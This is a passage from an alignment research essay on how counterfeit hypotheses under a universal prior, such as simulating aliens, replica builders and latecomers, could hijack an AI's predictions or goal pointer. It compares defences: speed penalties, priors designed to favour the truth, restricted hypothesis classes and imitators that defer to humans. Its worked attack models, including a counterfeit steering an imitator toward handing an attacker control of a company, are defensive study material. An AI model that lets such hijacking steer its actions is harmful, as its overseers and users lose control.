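Wei Dai's comment, which earned the largest prize ($120), argued that simulating quantum physics on an ordinary computer seems to take exponential time. Under a time penalty, the leading model could therefore be an alien superintelligence that runs efficiently and predicts the operator with its own shortcuts, rather than a simulation of physics. Cohen objected that a program which simulates aliens who run a prediction algorithm must be slower than one that just runs the algorithm. Dai agreed but thought the slower program might be shorter. He compared it to programming a robot, stranded on a planet without technology, to reach another star. A general intelligence with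 that goal may take less code than a list of solutions to every problem along the way.

Christiano made a related argument, which won another $35. Suppose physics takes 300 bits to describe and a good fast approximation takes a million (I invented these figures, but the argument depends only on the gap between them). A program that contains the approximation has to be a million bits long, but one that simulates scientists can start from a few hundred bits and let them derive it. The simulation might not even be slow, because in some programming languages its inhabitants could exploit a flaw in the code that simulates them and run their own code directly on the underlying machine.

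Cohen assigned a 97 percent probability to the inhabitants' algorithm running at least twice as slowly as it would on a machine built for it. A twofold slowdown adds one bit to the penalty under Levin's measure, but more than 10^12 bits with β = 0.999 and 10^15 steps per episode. Cohen's argument is therefore strong under exactly the penalties that also exclude a faithful simulation of the person. Christiano thought that the good arguments for a speed penalty applied only in the limit where description length hardly matters, because the penalty then rules out all reasoning.

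David Krueger won $20 for pointing out that an attacker may need less extra computation than it seems. A model that predicts people already has to simulate their thoughts about the future, and it can reuse part of that work if it goes on to simulate the future itself.

Rohin Shah described a counterfeit that saves time by not working out the consequences of some actions. It honestly predicts what would happen if BoMAI took the actions a human might take, but reports zero reward for any other action it dislikes. Cohen replied that such a model is either harmless or does the kind of extra computation that his assumption excludes. The same trick would be more dangerous against a value pointer, because nobody ever checks the pointer's answers.

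### Division by running time in QACI

QACI's weighting of locating programs, by length and running time, has the same form as Schmidhuber's prior, 2^(−2|p|)/t. For universes, the formula divides by the square of the number of steps, so the weight is roughly

2^(−2|p|) / n² = (2^(−|p|) / n)²,

which is the square of the weight under Levin's measure. Squaring every weight makes large leads larger but doesn't change which hypothesis is ahead.

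Leake and Persson use the division to penalise locating programs that compute the computationally demanding hash themselves. It does little against the outside simulator, which loses the equivalent of only 20 bits for a millionfold overhead, as under Levin's measure. A replica builder that waits until our universe is ten times its present age loses the equivalent of about three bits.

The division also affects honest locating programs. A program that reads the wrong part of the disk in a quarter of the time has a one-bit advantage over one that reads the right part. Designers can limit this advantage by storing the blob where a program can find and read it quickly.

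### Choosing a penalty

I think a log-time penalty is worth including in most designs, but not as the main defence. It penalises the intended hypothesis by a few hundred bits at most, which a long anchor can make up for, and it defeats fakes that need astronomically more computation. An exponential penalty needs a much stronger justification, because it may exclude the person before the attacker.

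A designer should compare total costs, not just running times. For a penalty P, the intended hypothesis leads by

(counterfeit length − intended length) + P(counterfeit steps) − P(intended steps).

The number of steps counted for producing a counterfeit should be the fewest a clever attacker could manage with, allowing for any approximations it might invent. The count should also include the steps used to build tables and compressed models, because otherwise Christiano's precomputation trick will defeat the penalty.

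BoMAI's designers would have another way to choose β. Dai asked whether any setting is both safe and useful, and how anyone could find it when trial and error is dangerous. Cohen suggested starting with a penalty so severe that the agent produces only noise, then gradually excluding the models that use the least computation until the agent performs at human level. This doesn't work for a one-shot pointer because there is no performance to watch. Its designers have to rely on estimates, and should check how changing those estimates affects the result.

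The penalty is probably too weak if:

- making the attacker a thousand times slower moves the comparison by only about ten bits, while the estimates of description length are uncertain by hundreds;
- the counterfeit stays ahead under any overhead that a competent civilisation would plausibly have;
- the argument for safety requires the attacker to simulate its victims in full, when it could reason about them instead.

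It is probably too strong if:

- a program that contains the identifying data verbatim outranks every program that computes them;
- a crude model of the person gains more from its speed than it loses by fitting the scans badly;
- the intended hypothesis falls behind when the person takes a year to answer instead of a week.

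## Changing what counts as simple and which hypotheses are admitted

Description lengths depend partly on choices designers make when they write the formula, and designers can make those choices with the attacker in mind. They can choose the language programs are written in, supply some components that add almost nothing to a program's length, give extra weight to certain places, or ban whole kinds of program.

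In the worst case of the running example, the intended hypothesis takes 600 bits (300 for physics, 200 for location and 100 for the bridge rule), and the counterfeit takes 260, including 100 for its universe and 100 for its target. The designers therefore have to close a gap of 340 bits. These figures are invented, but Christiano has put significant probability on hostile hypotheses outweighing the true one by a factor of 2^100 or more.

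### The reference machine

The reference machine is the general-purpose computer on which the prior measures program length. Suppose an *a*-bit translator lets machine U run programs written for machine V, and a *b*-bit translator lets V run programs written for U. Switching from U to V can make a hypothesis at most *b* bits longer or *a* bits shorter, so the lead of one hypothesis over another changes by at most *a* + *b* bits. With two 200-bit translators, designers could gain at most 400 bits by switching. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the data, because a program needs the translator only once.

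Forecasters can rely on enough data to overwhelm any fixed number of bits, but a pointer can't if a counterfeit matches all the data.

It is also difficult to design a language that keeps attackers out. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu imagines a version of Python that ignores every letter outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. A 1,000-letter program typed directly would need 10,000 letters. But Python's exec command runs quoted text as code, so the programmer can type those four letters ten times each and put the ordinary program in quotation marks, for a total of about 1,040. The extra length is about 40 letters, however long the program is. If the new language had security features that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass those too. Similarly, a language that makes hostile universes awkward to describe lengthens their descriptions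 by at most the length of an interpreter for a more convenient language.

Designers could instead choose a machine that gives our physics a short description. Suppose a program that starts with 0 automatically runs our physics, while one that starts with 1 is an ordinary program. The intended hypothesis now needs 1 bit for physics instead of 300, and an attacker from another universe needs 1 bit more than before. The totals are 301 and 261 bits, so the gap shrinks from 340 bits to 40. This would be illegitimate in a forecaster that is supposed to start without knowledge of the world, but a pointer's designers already know which world they live in. However, they would have to write down our physics, and the hypotheses for latecomers and replica builders would be shortened by the same amount.

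### Making the truth cheaper

Kosoy suggested a more systematic version in the discussion of *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. It aims to bring the correct hypothesis into "the same ballpark" as the hostile ones. Hypotheses could use the agent's source code, and perhaps also models of physics or bridge rules, with little added complexity. An instruction such as "find the place in spacetime where this code exists" then becomes short. Formally, each program gets an extra tape with the supplied strings on it, and the prior counts only the program's own bits.

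This offsets the anthropic update because the intended hypothesis no longer has to describe an arbitrary place on an arbitrary planet. Suppose the source code shortens the description of the location from 200 bits to 30, and supplied models shorten the descriptions of physics and the bridge rule to 10 bits each.

| Supplied at little cost | Intended hypothesis | Attacker who can't use it | Attacker who can |
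| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 600 | 260 | 260 |
| Source code | 430 | 260 | 190 |
| Source code and physics | 140 | 260 | 100 |
| Source code, physics and bridge rules | 50 | 260 | 70 |

The last column is included because counterfeit hypotheses can use the supplied strings too. A program can write the source code into the attacker's universe, where the inhabitants find it and look for whoever runs it. In the example, this shortens the description of the target from 100 bits to 30. If physics is supplied as well, the attacker with the shortest description may be one who lives in our own universe. The intended hypothesis goes from 340 bits longer than the counterfeit to 20 bits shorter, but the counterfeit remains among the hypotheses. A replica builder could eliminate that 20-bit advantage, since the computers on its copies of Earth run the same code.

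Kosoy treats this as only the first of two tiers. The second has to handle the uncertainty that remains when correct and hostile hypotheses have similar weights. Similar weights aren't enough to protect a pointer that simply averages the scorings, because the attacker can still get practically any action it wants.

Designers must also keep the anchor off the list of supplied strings. If every program could read the anchor without getting longer, the guesser in the earlier example would go from 660 bits behind to 340 bits ahead. The same applies to the source code, which no longer counts as identifying data once programs can read it this way.

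Nobody knows how to write down the bridge rule, but Kosoy later sketched a prior that would leave room for it. The prior first draws a "physics" program, weighted by length as usual. It then passes the program's output through a random finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time. The number of states comes from a distribution that allows very large automata. The idea is that physics is short but hard to compute, while bridge rules are easy to compute but may be long. Kosoy argued that if every hypothesis gets a large allowance for its bridge rule, a simulation hypothesis gains nothing from having a convenient one.

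Christiano had tried something similar and run into trouble with giant universes that carry out every possible computation. The bridge rule then picks out the desired one, so the complexity of the physics moves into the bridge rule, where it is not supposed to count. Kosoy answered that picking out a program this way takes far more bits than specifying it directly. Picking out an n-bit program takes a particular automaton with about n states, and the chance of finding it inside a random automaton with m states is about m^−n, much less than 2^−n. With n = 300 and m = 1,000, the selection takes about 3,000 bits instead of 300.

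The arithmetic that seems to answer Christiano's objection also applies to honest bridge rules. If our disk takes 100 states to read and the attacker's beacon takes 40, the attacker keeps its advantage, and each state now adds about ten bits. For the sketch to work, many different automata would have to read the disk equally well, or there would have to be some other way around this problem. Kosoy hoped for a theorem but didn't offer one.

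Christiano said the whole approach scared him, because any mistake in the prior might leave a gap for an attacker. Kosoy thinks most gaps are harmless, because a bias in the prior favours attackers from universes that fit the bias. Those attackers will tend to share the bias, so they will aim at worlds that also fit it, and ours may not be among them. This is plausible for attackers who reason from their own surroundings, but less convincing for the ones Christiano describes, who spend billions of years studying which priors other civilisations use.

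### Weighting places by importance

Leaving source code out of the measure of a hypothesis's complexity can't distinguish the real Earth from a zoo Earth, but much more may depend on what happens on the real one. Taylor therefore considers importance weighting, which gives more weight to predictors whose decisions affect more of the universe.

Suppose we measure importance by the number of stars a decision affects. If the real Earth's decision affects 10^22 stars and each zoo's affects one, the real Earth gains a factor of 10^22, or 73 bits. This exceeds the 40 bits that a trillion equally weighted copies give the attacker.

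However, designers have to choose the measure before the system has learned anything about the world. Taylor notes that some regions of space may be more habitable than others, so a good measure has to account for which regions matter. If it doesn't, aliens can give the zoo Earths access to a worthless region that the measure rates highly. In the example, suppose the designers measure volume instead of stars. The aliens let each zoo's message determine what happens in a huge stretch of empty space that counts for as much as 10^12 stars. A trillion zoos then have a combined importance of 10^24, a hundred times that of the real Earth, and the aliens have given up nothing they wanted. Taylor was pessimistic about getting the measure right in advance, and so was Christiano when they discussed it.

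A value pointer adds another problem. If controlling more of the universe gives a place more influence over the AI's goal, the AI can choose which place gets that influence, for example by giving a galaxy to a copy whose answer is easy to satisfy. Designers could prevent this by measuring importance only up to the launch, but almost all of the real Earth's importance comes from what happens afterwards.

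Christiano would prefer the system to take into account whatever an attacker inside one of its hypotheses would notice, rather than depend on a fixed measure. If the attacker sees that certain decisions matter more and simulates only those, the system should give those situations more weight for the same reason. The earlier proposal to write the anthropic update directly into a program corrects for one such insight. In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano said that his claim about hostile programs concerned the plain universal prior, not a version modified in this way. If designers wrote the instruction into the prior itself, the intended hypothesis wouldn't need the 60 bits that the instruction added in the earlier example. But they would need a formal definition of an important decision.

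Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* tries to make the general aim precise by defining "ascription universality", roughly the property that a question-answering system is better informed than any particular simpler computation. Christiano wants to know whether large teams of humans, with AI help, can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning. Whether the property could help defend a pointer depends heavily on what "simpler" means, because the attacker's program is short, but the civilisation inside it may do far more computing than the system that has to keep up with it.

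### Leaving hypotheses out

A more drastic option is to restrict the hypothesis class, the set of hypotheses that the prior admits. An excluded counterfeit has no weight, however short it is. But designers may exclude the true distribution as well, and then they lose the error bound from earlier. Predictions then depend on the nearest member of the class, which falls further behind the truth as the data grow. If that member wastes a hundredth of a bit on each bit of data, it falls 80 million bits behind on a gigabyte. If the designers have also overlooked a counterfeit that contains an exact copy of the person, that counterfeit outscores the nearest member by about 80 million bits, and the margin grows with more data.

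**Local models of a brain.** The designers could admit only programs that simulate one brain and nothing else. If they can enforce this, it excludes every attacker who needs a universe. This restriction would suit Christiano's pointer but not QACI, where someone has to read the question from a disk.

*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* gives a reason to think such a class might be large enough. With enough computing power, a learning algorithm's class may contain an accurate model of a human mind, making the mind "realizable", long before it contains one of the whole world. Kosoy is discussing AI that imitates people, and expects only that the imitation might be good enough in practice. A pointer needs a more accurate model, because a small error can grow over a thousand years of reflection. Designers could answer the objection that all brain models are approximate when the class included our whole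 world, but they can't answer it that way with this class.

**Programs of bounded length.** A cap on program length makes the hypothesis class finite, which simplifies some proofs, but it doesn't help against a counterfeit that is shorter than the intended hypothesis. In the example, the counterfeit is 260 bits and the intended hypothesis is 600, so any cap that admits the intended hypothesis also admits the counterfeit, and a cap of 500 bits would exclude only the intended hypothesis. A minimum length wouldn't help either, because an attacker can pad a program. The error bound holds only if the true program is below the cap, and nobody can measure that program's length.

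**Neural networks without shared weights** probably keep attackers out, because every step of computation needs its own parameters, but this also excludes any useful model of the person's future. Brain scans from Monday can set the parameters for Monday, but not the separate parameters for Tuesday. A large enough network can represent the person's true answer, but it can also represent every other possible answer, and the data give no reason to prefer the true one. This would only be inefficient for a forecaster that sees new data every day, but a pointer needs answers for days that nobody will ever observe.

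**The atheist prior.** Kosoy's "atheist prior" would exclude simulation hypotheses directly. Researchers would construct it using metacosmology, Kosoy's name for a hypothetical field that would study which simple laws produce universes with intelligent life, what the inhabitants tend to want, and what resources they have. This would give the designers a distribution over specific simulation hypotheses, and they could then remove those hypotheses from the prior. Kosoy warns that this might be very difficult. The knowledge could also be dangerous, and people would need to commit beforehand not to give in to blackmail from potential simulators.

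No algorithm can decide in general whether a program contains agents who simulate somebody. That matters less for a pointer, whose formula can refer to uncomputable things. Defining a simulation is harder. A rule against any universe that contains a simulation of the person would exclude our own as soon as an AI modelled its user in detail, so the rule would have to apply to the place where the formula reads the answer. It would then exclude answers from simulated computers but still admit zoo Earths and latecomers, whose computers are real.

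The hypothesis class includes the true person if our world isn't a simulation. If it is, the formula will pick some other hypothesis that fits the data, and the person in that hypothesis may not resemble the real one. Designers might accept this risk on the grounds that an AI inside a simulation controls little of importance.

Excluding simulators might also discourage them. In the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one commenter pointed out that an attacker will simulate an agent's observations only if it expects to gain influence by doing so, so an agent that ignored the possibility of being simulated would give it no reason to try. The objection was that nobody can decide to act independently of their beliefs on the grounds that those beliefs are "out to get you", because that is also a belief. This is a good objection for an agent, but designers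 writing a formula can leave out any hypotheses they like.

In an exchange with Kosoy, someone else doubted that programmers would have such fine control over an AI's hypotheses, and proposed making the AI averse to rethinking its whole picture of the world on anthropic grounds. If it noticed itself doing this, it would stop and ask for guidance. That might keep an ordinary AI from being fooled, but it can't repair a pointer, because a counterfeit with the most weight sets the AI's goal whether or not the AI thinks about simulators.

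### Priors that people endorse

Christiano came to think that the underlying mistake was using a prior that doesn't match what people believe. People believe that the universe is lawful and simple, not that it is a hypothesis in the mind of an agent solving a prediction problem. In *Better priors as a safety problem* (2020), he argued that a universal prior contains such beliefs both as a program that describes the world directly and as a program that describes a reasoner, who works out a better prior and uses it to find the world. Before looking at any data, the reasoner can see that it should concentrate on worlds that explain why it exists and in which its choices matter. If describing the reasoner takes fewer bits than its better prior saves, the indirect program gets more weight than the direct one, and the predictions then come from a reasoner with its own goals. Christiano proposed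 giving the system the right prior from the start, so that a reasoner inside it could not improve on that prior.

His companion essay, *Learning the prior*, proposed a way to train one. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains a simplified version with photographs of dogs. In the labelled photographs, every husky happens to be standing on snow. In the photographs that need labels, some huskies are on grass. The method works like this:

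1. People judge how plausible various sets of instructions Z are, and how likely a label y is for a photograph x if Z is true. Neural networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement.
2. A search looks for the Z that maximises log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z), where the sum covers the labelled photographs.
3. People use the winning Z to label a sample of the new photographs, and a network learns to imitate them on the rest.

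"A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with white pixels at the bottom" fit the labelled photographs equally well. Only the first term of the objective, which reflects what people find plausible, can separate them. People do the generalising from snow to grass, so the networks never have to.

As with the white pixels, the data can't rule out a counterfeit, so under a learned prior human judgement would decide. The intended hypothesis would then lead by as many bits as people's odds imply. If they give the counterfeits a 1 percent chance, the lead is only 6.6 bits, and averaging lets the attacker get any action that the person rates within about 0.01 of the best one. A 20-bit lead requires odds of about a million to one.

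People who think carefully about simulations may not offer such odds. Christiano wrote in the discussion of his essay that, by a simple count, the vast majority of people like us are in simulations, though he was unsure about more realistic ways of counting. Matolcsi thinks the argument does not depend on the universal prior, so he would presumably expect the problem to survive this change too. Still, most simulators may have no interest in a pointer's answers, and people could take that into account.

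The method also has practical difficulties, and Barnes calls the whole idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". Z has to include everything a neural network could learn from the data, in a form that people can understand and a computer can search. A long text might do for dog breeds, but it's much less clear how to write instructions for protein folding, for example. Barnes considers using a neural network with notes on what each part does. However, a dishonest note could call the snow detector a husky detector, and the network would fit the labelled data just as well. The hope is that people would find the note implausible when they saw that ears, tail and coat made no difference to the result.

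Even perfect instructions can still allow rare failures. Suppose a network trains on 10,000 human answers and then gives 100,000 of its own. If it gives a catastrophic answer to one question in 100,000 on average, it has about a 90 percent chance of giving none during training and a 63 percent chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method limits only average errors and that rare ones need a separate solution. Another reader asked how anyone could learn a safe prior by starting from one that may be hostile. An agent that can influence the first prior has an incentive to corrupt the second and make it look safe to anyone who inspects it.

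*Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) reports that Christiano first imagined Z as much bigger than a neural network, with a second network to summarise it. About a year later he had largely given this up and expected that Z would have to reflect the structure of the unaligned network. In 2022 Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thought that Z would probably end up as the network's weights. Learning a prior would then be much the same task as Chris Olah's "Microscope AI", in which people train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge themselves without running the network as an agent. One route to safety suggested in the discussion of *Notes on Learning the Prior* was to get "something like ELK" (eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows) to work, so that the model acts only on knowledge people can interpret. None of this has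 yet produced a prior that a designer could write into a formula.

The review also notes an ambiguity in what Z represents. Christiano wanted it to represent a whole distribution over hypotheses, but the procedure he described seems to pick the single best one. This matters for pointers because, with a single winner, a one-bit difference decides whether an attacker gets everything or nothing.

### Checking a class for attackers

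A reviewer can examine a proposed class by trying to build a counterfeit in it:

1. Write the intended hypothesis as a member of the class, at least in outline. If this is impossible, find the closest member and estimate how many bits it loses per bit of data.
2. Leave the world in that hypothesis unchanged, but read the answer from somewhere else. If the class admits the result, it admits a latecomer. Every class that contains our whole world and allows a free choice of location will fail here, so it needs some other defence against latecomers.
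3. Ask whether any member can run Conway's Game of Life on a large grid for a long time, as large convolutional networks can. A class that passes this check may still contain programs that reason about attackers without simulating them.
4. Look for an equivalent of Python's exec, such as an interpreter or a component whose settings can encode another program. Its length is the most that the restriction adds to an excluded program.
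5. Compare the weight of each counterfeit with that of the intended hypothesis. The commenter on Wyeth's post called an agent malign if the prior, given the observations, favours the world where that agent simulates them over the real one. A pointer needs a stricter standard, such as a 20-bit lead.

The reviewer should judge a class of "brain models" by what its programs can do, not by its label. Suppose each model is a network of simulated neurons with 10^14 adjustable connections and uses the same connections at every moment. Such a network can run the Game of Life on an enormous grid, and most settings of its connections are nothing like a brain. To keep attackers out, the designers would have to limit the connections to ones a human brain could have, without excluding the person they scanned.

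## Acting only where the leading hypotheses agree

A better prior can reduce a counterfeit's weight, but nobody has found one that is sure to exclude every counterfeit. Designers can also limit what any that remain can do by letting the system act only when every plausible hypothesis would allow it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) develops this idea for an imitator, a program that makes decisions in a person's place and can hand any decision back to them. The imitator starts with no information about the person and gets no practice rounds, so its mistakes are permanent.

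### How the imitator decides

Each hypothesis is a model of the person that gives a probability to every action they might take next. At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It multiplies each model's prior weight by the probabilities that the model gave to the person's actual choices. The imitator's own choices don't count as evidence.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The designers choose α, which should be small.
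3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose the imitator answers requests for a company's data, α is 0.05, and three models remain: the true one, a crude but honest one, and a counterfeit that has copied the true one so far. On a routine request, the true model and the counterfeit both assign probabilities of 70 percent to approving, 20 percent to refusing and 10 percent to delaying. The crude model assigns 60, 30 and 10 percent. The lowest probabilities for the three actions are 60, 20 and 10 percent, which add up to 90, so the imitator asks the person the remaining 10 percent of the time.

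Then a request arrives that would give the attacker control of the company.

| | Weight | Approve | Refuse | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True model | 30% | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| Crude model | 10% | 2% | 80% | 18% |
| Counterfeit | 60% | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Lowest | | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A predictor that averages the models by weight would approve with 59 percent probability. The imitator approves by itself with 1 percent probability and asks the person with 97 percent probability. If the person refuses, as they probably will, the counterfeit falls from 60 percent of the weight to 1.7 percent, and the imitator drops it.

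This works only because the imitator kept an honest model. If the counterfeit had carried a thousand times the weight of each of the others (a lead of ten bits), both honest models would have failed the test in step 2. The imitator would then have approved with 98 percent probability and would never have asked.

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar change to the common safeguard of keeping a trained language model close to a trusted one. They would replace the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

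### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems assume that the class contains the true model, with prior weight w. Let |A| be the number of possible actions and θ_t the probability that the imitator asks at step t. Then

P(the imitator keeps the true model at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w

E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ |A| × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12).

According to the first line, if α is a million times smaller than w, the chance of ever dropping the truth is at most one in a million. The sum in the second line is finite even over infinitely many steps, so the imitator asks less and less often, although it may never stop completely.

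As long as the imitator keeps the true model among its leading hypotheses, it never takes an action by itself with more probability than the person would. It may also ask the person, who may then choose that action. If it asks with probability θ_t, the total probability of the action is at most (1 + θ_t) times the person's own, so a single step can at most double the risk. These factors multiply over time, so the bound on bad events depends on how often the imitator asks.

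Let p be the probability that some event would happen within t steps if the person made every decision, and let s be the right-hand side of the bound on asking. The probability that the event happens under the imitator, while it keeps the true model throughout, is at most

t²s / [log(t²s / 27p) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3))]³.

This assumes that the world responds to an action the same way no matter who chose it. The bound approaches zero as p does, but very slowly.

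The method performs much better in the paper's toy example than the theorems guarantee. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. There are 531,441 models of the agent, and α is 10^−14. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation, the imitator asked 487 times on average and no client quit. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's upper bound on the sum of θ_t³ is 2 × 10^50. The bound on bad events is then useful only for events that the agent herself would cause with a probability below about 1 in 10^(10^19).

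Cohen and colleagues point out that designers could improve the bounds by having the person make the first N decisions and treating the resulting weights as the prior. This helps if most wrong models make an early mistake. They can't offer general guidance on estimating w, and they admit that in many settings no model in the class will match the person exactly.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) has a comparable result for an agent that seeks rewards and defers to mentors. In the first T steps, the agent spends on the order of T^(2/3) log T steps exploring under a mentor and only a constant number deferring for safety. The analysis again depends on the prior weight given to the true hypothesis.

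### When the truth is far behind

Cohen presented the paper in a post called *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, where much of the discussion is about counterfeits that outweigh the truth. Koen Holtman showed there what can happen if α is too large. Suppose there are ten billion equally weighted models, and all but the true one behave perfectly until the person is distracted, then select actions that kill them. With α = 10^−4, the imitator keeps only 10,000 of the tied models, so the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. If the true model is excluded, the imitator kills the person without asking first. The person then takes no further actions, and the evidence comes to favour models in which they always intended to get themselves killed. With α = 10^−11, the imitator keeps every model, and the true one prevents the killing.

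But keeping more models means asking more questions. Christiano described a worst case with N models, one of them true, in which the others arrange their errors so that the imitator has to ask about all N decisions. He thought the true model's prior weight, w, was probably below 2^(−10^14). Cohen replied that most wrong models would fail almost immediately, so the number of questions would at first grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. Christiano agreed, but said this phase must end if there are any competent attackers, since they rarely make mistakes.

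Kosoy sketched a simpler algorithm that shows both phases. The person chooses 0 or 1, and each model predicts the choice with certainty. The designers assume that the true model has a prior weight of at least δ, and that all counterfeits together have at most ε. They discard any model lighter than δ. Let p0 and p1 be the weights of the surviving models that predict 0 and 1. The algorithm then

- answers 0 if p0 > p1 + ε, or if no surviving model predicts 1;
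- answers 1 if p1 > p0 + ε, or if no surviving model predicts 0;
- asks the person otherwise.

If an answer leads by more than ε, it would have won without the counterfeits. While the surviving weight is well above ε, each question eliminates about half of it, so this phase takes about log₂(1/ε) questions. After that, each question eliminates at least one model of weight δ or more, so this phase takes at most about ε/δ questions. If the truth is d bits behind the counterfeits combined, ε/δ is 2^d. Christiano expected the square of this number if the person's choices are partly random.

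| Truth behind by | Questions, predictable person | Questions, partly random person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 bits | 1,000 | a million |
| 20 bits | a million | 10^12 |
| 100 bits | 10^30 | 10^60 |
| 340 bits | 2 × 10^102 | 5 × 10^204 |

Answering a million questions (about 2^20) at one a minute would take nearly two years without a break, so one patient person could make up for at most about 20 bits.

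Cohen objected that a single question exposes even a heavily weighted counterfeit. Christiano answered that if a counterfeit is 100 bits shorter than the truth, there must be about 2^100 counterfeits shorter than the truth, because anyone can add useless bits to a program. Each of these could betray the person at a different time. Cohen doubted that their betrayals would be spread out like this, since a model that betrays early only uses up the person's patience for the benefit of the others.

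Christiano's reply works without any such sacrifice. Suppose the person will answer a billion questions and there are two billion competent attackers. Among the two billion best opportunities for betrayal, at least one must have no more than a 50% chance of a question. A competent attacker can therefore expect to do at least half the harm that the two-billionth-best opportunity allows.

The imitator also needs more computing power. Christiano expects efficient systems to run a single hypothesis most of the time, whereas this algorithm has to run every model with at least as much weight as the true one, which could multiply the computation by 2^d. Designers might use a group of separately trained neural networks instead, but one commenter worried that the networks would all make the same mistakes, leaving no true model among them to disagree.

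Christiano took seriously the possibility that the true hypothesis would lag by 100 bits, but Cohen's best guess was that it would be ahead. Cohen and Hutter still reject Christiano's argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the common objection that a hidden agenda makes a hypothesis longer.

### Abstaining when nobody can answer

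A value pointer can use the first three steps of the method but not the fourth, because nobody can ask a person what they would conclude after a thousand hypothetical years. When the hypotheses disagree, the AI can only abstain or fall back on something the designers chose beforehand.

One version of the rule would keep every hypothesis that passes the α test and assign each action its lowest score under any of them. The AI would act only if some action's assigned score reached a threshold, such as 0.5.

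In the running example's worst case, where the intended hypothesis is 340 bits behind, an α below 2^−340 would keep that hypothesis, and the person's low scores would block the attacker's action. But every other hypothesis above the cutoff could also block any action, and some attacker would surely reject everything, so the AI would do no harm but would almost certainly never act.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves that, as observations accumulate, the true theory ends up with all the weight, provided it started with some. But a pointer's answers are never observed, so the same hypotheses would block the same actions however many observations accumulated.

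If the intended hypothesis is 20 bits ahead, α = 0.001 removes the counterfeits and the AI can act. But averaging is also nearly harmless with such a lead. The agreement rule is therefore most useful to designers who don't know which hypothesis is ahead and who can accept an AI that does nothing. They might not be able to accept that if other people are running less cautious systems. Christiano raised the possibility that all the well-behaved systems would stop at the same time.

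Designers could make the person's reflection easier to check by dividing it into steps that a real person could carry out. Christiano suggested using the imitator to run HCH, in which a person answers a question with help from imitations of that person, who can consult further imitations. Whenever the models disagreed about a step, someone could ask the real person. A thousand years of reflection in one-day steps takes about 365,000 steps, so to keep the total risk of a corrupted step below 1 percent, the risk per step must be less than one in 36 million. The system would also have to run the steps, which a pointer only has to define. Christiano also thought that HCH probably wouldn't have the right values even if every imitation were faithful.

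### Learning only near-term goals

Kosoy proposed another way to keep getting feedback, in the discussion of *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. It is the second tier of the approach whose first tier shortens the description of the true hypothesis. The AI infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Its hypotheses agree about what the person will do at some future times and disagree about others. The AI heavily discounts the times when they disagree, and learns only the goals that matter before those times.

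Suppose a counterfeit agrees with the true hypothesis about the next 30 days. The AI can learn what the person wants to achieve in that time, such as staying healthy, protecting their savings and keeping their options open. On day 30 the counterfeit makes a false prediction and loses most of its weight, so the AI can plan further ahead. Attackers can shorten the period over which the AI plans, but they can't choose its goals. The goals must include what the person wants their situation to be on day 30, or the AI might run up debts due on day 31.

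These are instrumental goals, things the person wants for the sake of something else. Kosoy thought an AI could plausibly learn them safely this way. Someone replied that the approach was decent if instrumental goals are enough and some procedure can build on them, and compared it to "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a KWIK learner as one that must either predict accurately or output "I don't know". After an "I don't know", it observes the answer, possibly with noise. The run fails if any prediction is inaccurate. An adversary picks the questions, and the number of "I don't know" outputs must stay below a fixed limit. With a finite hypothesis class H and noise-free answers, the learner can predict when all the surviving hypotheses agree and output "I don't know" otherwise. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis,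 so |H| − 1 of them are enough.

In one of their examples, a bar has 30 regular customers. One always starts a fight unless another particular customer is there to prevent it. There are 870 possibilities for who these two are, so a learner can predict fights after saying "I don't know" at most 869 times, even though the customers can form about a billion different groups.

Refusing to guess can also greatly increase how often a learner has to ask for the answer. Suppose the answer is yes only when certain features, out of n, are all present. A learner that guesses "no" when uncertain makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times. For n = 100, that is at most 101 mistakes compared with about 10^15 requests for the answer. Noise adds to the number of requests. Estimating a coin's bias to within 0.01 with 99 percent confidence takes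 about 26,500 flips by the standard bound.

KWIK learning and Kosoy's proposal both require somebody to observe the answer eventually, which never happens with a value pointer. Designers who adopt Kosoy's proposal would therefore give the AI a different goal, based on what the person actually does, instead of securing the pointer they had.

### Averaging and bargaining in QACI

QACI doesn't abstain when hypotheses disagree, because it averages or bargains over the scoring functions from all the located answers. Leake and Persson considered having the answers describe a utility function over worlds instead, so that the AI might disregard hypotheses in which it is in a hijacked simulation and controls little of the future. They weren't sure this would help.

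Suppose the intended hypothesis has 90 percent of the weight, a counterfeit has the other 10 percent, and the attacker behind the counterfeit can assign any scores from 0 to 1.

| Rule | What the attacker can impose | What the attacker can block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest score, floor of 0.5 | Any action the person scores at 0.5 or more | Every action |
| Weighted average | Any action within about 0.11 of the person's best | The person's best, if another action is that close |
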